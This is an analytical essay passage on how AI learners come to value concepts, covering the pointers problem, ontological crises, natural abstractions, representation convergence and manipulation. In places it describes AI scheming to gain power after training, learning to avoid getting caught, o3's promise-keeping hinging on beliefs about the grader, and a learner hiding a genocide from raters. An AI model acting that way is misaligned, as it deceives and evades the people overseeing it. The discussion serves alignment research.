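One could reply to all these puzzles that a trained value function is a definite set of numbers. If "smile" has a weight of 0.8 and "happiness" a weight of 0.2, the machine will rate any thought by those weights, and there is nothing else to discover about what it values. Quine's linguist and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer had trouble because they could observe only behavior, whereas an engineer can inspect the weights. Even the question about grue has an answer, because the value function either responds to the date or doesn't.

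This is a good reply to the claim that nothing is settled, but the weights don't show which values belong to means and which to ends. A cake box can have the same value as something that brings reward immediately. To tell whether the box is valued as a means, we have to see whether it keeps its value when it no longer leads to cake. The agents that kept collecting keys after they had enough for the chests treated a former means as if it were an end.

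The weights also don't show which ratings are mistakes. Suppose a machine passes a shop window at dusk and rates a smiling mannequin as highly as a happy person. It may have taken the mannequin for a person, or it may value mannequins. We could let it look more closely and see whether the rating falls. This test is useful, but it relies on the machine's later judgment being correct. Kripke, considering a similar reply about calculating machines, argued that we can't tell from a machine's actual behavior when it has malfunctioned, because this depends on what its designer meant it to do.

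The weights turn active concepts into a number, whereas *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defines a person's values as a function of outcomes, where an outcome is a set of complete possible worlds. For example, the outcome that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome includes every possible world where the tower is in Rome. To get from weights on concepts to values of this kind, we have to know which worlds each concept applies to.

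### Pointers to things that may not exist

John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. *The Pointers Problem* starts from the fact that most of what people care about is latent variables, which a world-model infers rather than observes directly. For instance, we care whether someone is happy, but the smile we see might be a fixed grimace. We also want people to actually be happy, not just seem happy to us. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a good life, even though they will never find out.

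But a latent variable exists only in someone's model and may not correspond to anything outside that model. Wentworth asks what a machine should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants ghosts to be happy and won't be satisfied with a false belief that they are. If there are no ghosts, the machine can't satisfy this wish. It will make bad predictions if it relies on the person's model of the world, but a better model may contain nothing that matches "ghost".

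In another example, a machine learns what people want by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but people notice it only when a picture shows a news report of mass graves. The machine learns that they dislike such reports and chooses a world where the killing stays out of the news. This resembles a smile detector that cannot detect the suffering behind a smile, except that here the detector is a person's judgment, based on incomplete information.

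Some concepts are much easier to match than "ghost". Wentworth gives the example of "tree", a pattern that recurs all over the world. Even an alien could discover that it can learn something about other trees by studying one. If "happiness" names a pattern like this, a machine with a very different world-model could still have a counterpart for it.

The same difficulty arises within a single learner as its world-model improves. Its value function learned to assign value to the old model's concepts, and the new model may divide the world into different ones.

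### When the concepts change

An agent's ontology is its account of what exists. When that account changes, an artificial agent can go through what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms at all, and it has to work out what its goal means.

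De Blanc proposes translating the new model's states into the old model's states and then applying the old goal. In a small test, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program looks for a translation between the two models that lets each be used to predict, as accurately as possible, the other's observations and the effects of its moves. The best of ten attempts matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old inner ones. The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as we would expect.

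The goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the end of the corridor. Suppose it had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The same translation gives the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5, although the agent never valued being partly on its square. Happiness is more like an inner square, since a learner has to infer it from what it sees and hears. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

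An agent could avoid such crises if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as its reward signal, because those don't change when its model of the world does. De Blanc rejects this because designers want the agent to change the world, not its inputs.

A concept can also split. Suppose "happiness" has a value of 1, and the learner then discovers that it has been treating pleasure and life satisfaction, which always occurred together in training, as a single thing. A new drug gives people pleasure without satisfaction.

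| What happens to the old value | Pleasure and satisfaction together | The drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each new concept gets half | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Pleasure" gets all of it | 1 | 1 |
| "Satisfaction" gets all of it | 1 | 0 |
| Both new concepts start at zero | 0 | 0 |

The first three options are the same for every training case, and neither the old weight nor the rewards that produced it favor one of them. If the learner keeps updating, new rewards will decide among them, but a smile detector will also fire when people on the drug smile, which favors "pleasure". If the learner has stopped updating, the result depends on how the program carries values over to new concepts, which its designer may never have considered.

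Byrnes thinks this could happen years after a machine has earned people's trust. In *The technical alignment problem*, he imagines a machine whose goal is to do what its human supervisor wants. At first it thinks of the supervisor as a single rational agent. Later it learns that people have conflicting desires that change with the context, and it's no longer clear what the goal refers to. In another example, a machine that has been helpful for seven years reads a philosophy book and becomes convinced that everything has a mind. It might then stop valuing people's lives above those of rocks.

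In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes compares giving a machine fixed desires to building on "shifting sand". Even without a crisis, a machine that values human flourishing will meet cases that fit some of the concept's associations but not others. His example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person would think about it from several angles and notice how each one felt, which on Byrnes's account means consulting innate social reactions again. A machine without such reactions might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

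Byrnes suspects that we underestimate the problem because phrases like "human flourishing" are partly synonyms for "good". When we ask whether a strange future counts as flourishing, we are largely asking whether we approve of it, so the concept seems to extend reliably to new cases. A machine that learned the concept from our past uses of it would not have our reactions to guide it.

One reader of the essay doubts that machines would be so helpless, because language models already reason in detail about unusual moral cases, using intuitions from human writing and later training. The reader also thinks much of human morality comes from culture rather than innate reactions. For most of history, few people objected to slavery, even among those who saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes anticipates part of this reply, pointing out that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions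 to it, so many cases that seem strange to us are familiar to a language model. But a truly new case would be as foreign to it as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

Researchers also disagree about how bad the results would be. Some expect a machine with badly extended concepts to cause human extinction, while others expect gradual drift or a good future that falls short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards the worse outcomes, but admits he doesn't have a crisp argument for this.

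A designer might avoid the problem by choosing a goal with sharp boundaries, but Byrnes knows of no concept that would stay sharp in every future a machine could bring about, be safe for a powerful machine to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from other dangerous machines. Turner's example, diamonds, is a sharper concept than most, but a powerful machine that pursued diamonds single-mindedly would not be safe.

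## Whether learners settle on human concepts by default

Some researchers expect a learner's concepts to be more stable, and more like ours, than the examples of ontological crises suggest. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different learners will arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured.

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a forest. It would predict everything the trees do, but it would have no variable for "tree", and we would need a complicated rule to pick out the trees. Yet researchers have found simple variables for trees in neural networks that learned only to predict their data, sometimes a single neuron that becomes active when there is a tree.

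Wentworth's explanation is that the exact position of a molecule in a tree has no predictable effect on anything far away, because random disturbances in between drown it out. A few facts about the tree do help to predict distant things, including other trees. A learner that can't track every molecule does best to keep those facts and drop the rest, and the concept "tree" summarizes them. He thinks "human" is a summary of the same kind, and that it includes people's values much as "tree" includes a branching pattern.

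He gives a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will represent human values in some simple way. If they do, he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that further training on human feedback will make a system pursue those values. Although his is the best-known statement of the optimistic case, he puts the overall chance of success at about 10 percent, and perhaps half that in the long run.

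One of the two estimates is about whether the learner's world-model contains the intended concept, and the other is about whether reward attaches value to that concept. A learner could have exactly our concept of happiness and still value smiles instead.

### When one learner's concept must be present in another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about whether the concept is present. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two separate regions of a gas. Each of them explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, but the two variables may be different. Alice's variable, Λ (lambda), is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

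Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that once we know Λ, one part gives us no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part is enough to work out Λ. H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. We can measure it in either region, and once we know it, the molecules in one region give us almost no further information about those in the other.

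Suppose Bob's variable also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of working out her variable from Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable carries all the information that the two parts share. If Alice can work out hers from either part alone, it is shared information, so Bob's variable contains it. Conversely, Bob could use the complete details of X₁ as his variable, or those of X₂. Alice must be able to work out her variable in both cases, so each part must be enough to determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

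The result also holds approximately. If each part leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits.

For example, suppose a person is equally likely to be happy or unhappy for a whole afternoon, and each sign we observe, such as a smile or a tone of voice, is right nine times in ten, independently of the others. We start with 1 bit of uncertainty about the person's happiness. Observing one sign leaves 0.47 bits, so happiness is far from being a natural latent between one smile and one remark. Observing five signs leaves only 0.04 bits, so happiness is close to a natural latent between five signs from early in the afternoon and five from later. Any learner that fully explains why these two groups of signs resemble each other must have nearly all the information about the person's happiness somewhere in its model.

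"Smile" can also pass the same test. Either half of a mouth is usually enough to tell that someone is smiling, and once we know that, many of the remaining details in the two halves are roughly independent. The theorem can show that two learners share both concepts, but it gives no reason to expect them to value one rather than the other.

It also doesn't guarantee that Bob has a separate variable for Alice's concept. His model could be the simulation of every molecule. We could calculate the temperature from that simulation, but no variable in it would represent temperature, so a value function that assigns weights to concepts would have nothing to weight. Wentworth and Lorell have an intuition, but not a theorem, that learners with limited capacity will represent natural latents explicitly, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation.

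### Do separately trained networks become alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The researchers measured this by finding each item's nearest neighbors in one network's internal representation and checking how many were also its neighbors in another's. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another than weaker models did. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbors for each caption matched a vision model's neighbors for the corresponding picture.

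Huh and colleagues suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. But the highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether this counts as strong agreement. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbors each, two unrelated representations would overlap by about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The highest overlap was therefore far above chance, though more than eight in ten neighbors still differed.

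Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence was a statistical artifact. On several common measures, wide networks look similar by chance. Deep networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match tends to be better even between unrelated networks. The researchers corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and measuring how high the scores still were.

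After this correction, a widely used measure of overall geometry no longer rose steadily with the size of the language model, and its correlation with the model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a measure of shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on how close they are.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this understates the agreement. They connected all the items in each representation using the shortest possible set of links, then counted the links two networks shared. This measure covers the whole collection, and it too rose with the networks' capacity after the same correction. Agreement weakened at both scales when they also required the distances to match.

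The distances between concepts could matter for a value function, which has to generalize from rewarded cases to new ones. Two learners might both place "contented" next to "happy" but place "sedated" at different distances from it. If value spreads to similar concepts, they could make quite different choices about a sedative.

Most of this work compares networks that recognize pictures or predict text. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied systems that predict what will happen after an action, which are closer to Byrnes's brain-like learner. They trained the same kind of predictor on the outputs of several fixed vision networks, in five simulated environments with tasks such as navigating a maze and moving a rope. Predictors that used three families of transformer generally became more alike as they trained, but the one that used ResNet,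 an older convolutional network, did not become more like the others.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture. But the ResNet system was the worst planner in four of the five environments, so it may have stayed different partly because it had learned less. If architecture is the reason, the result counts against the strongest form of the hypothesis, since a brain-like machine might differ from a human brain more than a convolutional network differs from a transformer.

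*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), similarity measures can't settle this, for the same reason that we can't tell what a frog represents when it snaps at both flies and pellets. Two networks that group the same pictures together could both be representing happy people, or both be representing smiles.

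The networks may also resemble one another and us because people wrote the captions and took the photographs, and because developers often aim for systems that think like people, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. They limit their hypothesis to systems that must do many tasks well, and expect that a narrow system may find a shortcut. The CoinRun agent that apparently never represented the coin is an example.

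None of these experiments tested what a network values. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) comes closest, because it examined what language models do with their shared representations. It reports that models with similar representations can still reason differently, and that they encode task-relevant information without using it. "Happiness" could likewise be present in a learner's world-model without affecting its plans.

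### Electrons, trees and values

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* holds that the boundaries of human value categories are unnatural, because they depend on what we happen to care about. He has since said that he wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons in an AI, but that he expects less overlap with human concepts about actions, and much less with reflective concepts, which depend on the mind that uses them. For example, people judge whether something is easy to understand partly by how much effort it takes them, while an AI that never experiences effort might classify problems by which of its methods work on them. Yudkowsky counts human values as reflective concepts, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

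One reply is that a machine can represent our reflective concepts as facts about us. Knowing what people find easy helps a machine predict which textbook a student will give up on, even if the machine never finds anything difficult. Predicting people also requires knowing what they want. Wentworth accepts that a machine would use such a concept to model people, rather than use it as people do. He has also clarified that his optimism is mainly about the things people care about, and that he is less sure "human values" is itself a natural abstraction.

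I think the reply rebuts the claim that the concept will be missing, but it gives little reason to believe that the machine will value what the concept describes. A salesman, for example, may understand a customer's wishes perfectly and use that understanding only to close the sale.

Byrnes adds in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that to judge a new technology, a machine has to judge the world that would exist after people adopted it, and that world may have different natural abstractions from ours. In the earlier example, pleasure and life satisfaction might form one natural concept until someone invents the drug that separates them. A concept that is right for a learner's training environment could therefore be wrong for evaluating its most ambitious plans.

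### From having a concept to valuing it

The less likely half of Wentworth's case starts from the fact that any feedback we collect about what people want is only a proxy for what they want. He hopes that a learner that already has a simple concept of real human values will use it to predict the feedback, because this is easier than working out how people produced the feedback.

This requires luck. Wentworth describes a window in which the data is good enough to direct the learner to human values, but noisy enough that the learner never discovers that the data-collection process itself fits the data better. He says this window may not exist.

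A rough calculation shows how noise could help by slowing a learner's shift away from the concept it initially favors. Suppose the learner starts out considering "happiness" 1,000 times as likely as "what the raters will approve of" to explain its rewards. When the two conflict, the raters reward what they approve of, apart from random errors. If 10 percent of these rewards are wrong, each one that matches the raters' approval multiplies the odds in favor of "what the raters will approve of" by 9, and each one that doesn't divides them by 9. On average, about four conflicting cases cancel the initial 1,000-to-1 advantage. If 40 percent are wrong, it takes about 85.

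Noise therefore only delays the switch to the proxy, and 85 conflicting cases is not many for a machine that learns for years. With more noise, the learner also takes longer to rule out concepts worse than either of these, such as "smile".

The calculation assumed that the intended concept starts with a large advantage. Byrnes's example of the misleading machine challenges this assumption, because he expects the machine to learn "don't get caught" first. If he is right, the proxy has the advantage from the first update, and there is no early period of good values for noise to prolong.

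Trial and error wouldn't necessarily help. Wentworth imagines developers trying many kinds of feedback and keeping the systems that seem to do what people want. He thinks the main risk here is deception, not always deliberate, because this process selects systems for looking good.

### Counting the wrong concepts

Pessimists sometimes argue that because there are vastly more ways to get human values wrong than to get them right, a learner that fits its training data will almost certainly have some wrong version. Yudkowsky's count of the ways to sort small black-and-white pictures can suggest this conclusion.

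Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this style of argument in 2024. They were answering the claim that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later, because so many different goals would lead an AI to scheme. They pointed out that a parallel argument gives a false result. Of the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, so if counting functions were enough, we should expect trained networks to be useless on anything new. In practice, they often generalize well, because training strongly favors some functions over others and a count ignores this.

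This is a good objection to giving every possible concept an equal chance, but a pessimist can redo the count with unequal chances. Suppose each extra bit in a concept's shortest description halves the chance that a learner will adopt it. Suppose also that the intended concept takes 10 bits to describe and that 1,000 wrong concepts take 25 bits each.

| Concepts that fit the rewards | Chance of the intended concept |
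|---|---|
| The intended concept and 1,000 wrong ones, all equally likely | 0.1% |
| The same concepts, weighted by simplicity | 97% |
| The same, plus one wrong concept of 8 bits | 20% |

With these weights, a single simple rival gets most of the probability, and the thousand complicated alternatives hardly matter. So even if Belrose and Pope are right about counting, that doesn't answer Byrnes. He has named one wrong concept that fits every punishment and seems at least as easy to learn as the right one, so his argument doesn't depend on how many others there are. The shortcut experiments also suggest that networks favor features that are easy to extract, which may not be the ones people meant.

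### What a model learns before the rewards begin

Carlsmith's point that language models learn human concepts early is a reason to expect the weights to favor those concepts. In terms of cue competition, the concept of honesty is already available when the first reward arrives, so it doesn't have to displace an established proxy.

He also notes that researchers often find recognizable concepts inside networks, but he warns that this evidence is selective, because a researcher is more likely to notice and report a variable for honesty than one that corresponds to nothing in human thought. He adds that when language models have misbehaved, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognize, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model pursuing a truly alien long-term goal.

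The argument applies less well to the learner Byrnes has in mind. That learner would build its world-model from its own experience and receive rewards from the beginning, so "smile" might gain value first. A designer could copy the order Carlsmith describes by letting the machine observe people for a long time before switching on the rewards. But this would also give the concept "what people approve of" time to form, as it does in a language model that has read about people seeking approval.

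Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that models' motives are strange, but argues that they may be safe anyway if we don't ask too much of them. A machine that reshapes the whole future to suit its values might need to have exactly the right ones, while one that follows instructions only has to refuse opportunities to go rogue in the situations it actually meets. He compares it to an image classifier that makes mistakes no person would make on specially altered pictures, yet works well enough in ordinary use. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in this way for systems more intelligent than people.

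### Manipulation and free will

If Carlsmith is right, the most important concepts are ones like corrigibility and not manipulating people, rather than happiness. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026) that these concepts seem simple only because people are confused about agency.

In that picture, a person's will is a starting point with no causes behind it. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the action back to Bob's will instead of yours and say he manipulated you. Empowering someone means letting them carry out their own will. A corrigible machine leaves important decisions to its supervisor's will. But people's desires have causes, including hormones, upbringing and what other people tell them. Byrnes argues that the better a machine can model those causes, the less sense it can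 make of the idea that a decision really came from the person.

He has looked for a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on this picture, and thinks none of the candidates solves his problem:

- A machine could avoid changing what people would have wanted without it. But telling someone a plain fact can change what they want.
- It could give people information without caring what they conclude. Byrnes doubts that such a machine could teach anyone a difficult idea, because a good teacher has to care whether the student understands.
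- We could call someone an agent when we can predict the outcomes they bring about more easily than the steps they take. Someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips, who then pursued them cleverly, would still count as an agent.
- We could compare the machine's influence with what the person would conclude after ideal reflection. Byrnes thinks this deserves consideration, but knows of no reward function or training environment that would give a brain-like machine such an abstract motive.

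Byrnes is not reassured that people share the confused picture and still help one another. The moon seems to follow us as we walk at night, but a person with this impression can still calculate lunar trajectories for NASA because they use a different model to do so. A machine might similarly keep a crude concept of manipulation while planning with an accurate model of people. If the accurate model never activated the crude concept, the machine's aversion to manipulation would have no effect.

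An observer that tracked every molecule of a gas wouldn't need the concept of temperature either. But temperature is a natural latent, so by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem we could still recover it from the observer's model, as long as that model made the same predictions about the gas as ours. Manipulation may resemble temperature, which has a definition independent of our intuitions, or it may resemble the moon that seems to follow us. Byrnes's failed definitions are evidence that it resembles the moon, but not very strong evidence, since people could tell hot from cold long before anyone could define temperature.

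One commenter on the essay argues that a good concept of non-manipulation must exist. A general intelligence solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could gain by taking over the parts working on others, the whole system would fail, so any successful intelligence must have some way of preventing this. The commenter admits that the argument doesn't identify the solution. Byrnes replies that the human mind has no such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater for a party doesn't ruin it with too much heat because they keep the party in mind. The commenter answers that people often do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget its purpose. Byrnes agrees, but thinks they learn from the disappointment afterwards.

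Even if the commenter is right, the machine would have learned only to stop its own parts from manipulating one another. That wouldn't by itself lead it to treat people the same way.

### Observations that would separate these views

The disagreements are partly about future machines, but each view implies predictions that researchers could begin to test on smaller systems. Some of the predictions below extrapolate from the arguments, which rarely came with proposed experiments.

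| View | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction hypothesis | Capable learners with different designs have simple variables for the same things, including what people want | The variables for what people want differ widely, or disappear as learners improve |
| *Alignment By Default* | With noisy feedback, value attaches to the intended concept first and may move to the proxy later | The proxy has more value from the start |
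| Yudkowsky on reflective concepts | Learners agree about trees and electrons but much less about concepts such as "easy to understand" | Learners with no human text form these concepts as readily as "tree" |
| Byrnes on honesty | Aversion to getting caught develops before aversion to misleading people | The order is reversed, although punishment still depends on detection |
| Byrnes on manipulation | The concept has less influence on plans as the learner's model of people improves | Learners that predict people better avoid manipulation just as reliably when it would pay |
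| Carlsmith | Concepts learned before the rewards begin are more likely to shape motives | Teaching the concept later makes no difference |

Testing what a learner values requires more than comparing representations. Researchers could place a learner among simulated people whose happiness they control, let it form its world-model without rewards, and find the variables for "smile" and "happiness". They could then switch on a noisy smile detector as the reward and measure how the value of each concept changes. *Alignment By Default* predicts that the learner will value "happiness" more than "smile" for a while, and that more noise will make this period longer. If the learner values "smile" more from the first rewards in every run, then already having the concept of happiness did not help.

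Researchers could test Carlsmith's argument by training two language models on the same text, but withholding most of the writing about honesty from one of them until its reinforcement learning was under way. The comparison would be imperfect, because withholding that writing would also remove much of what the model could learn about people.

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues gives some evidence about concepts learned early. OpenAI's o3 had presumably learned what a promise was long before its reinforcement learning. Yet whether the late version kept a promise to its supervisor depended largely on what it believed about the grader. The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if developers had deliberately rewarded honesty.

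Byrnes's prediction about manipulation is the hardest to test in time because it concerns machines that understand people better than people understand themselves. Researchers can look for a trend in weaker systems, but a concept that works reliably up to the human level could still lose its influence above that level.
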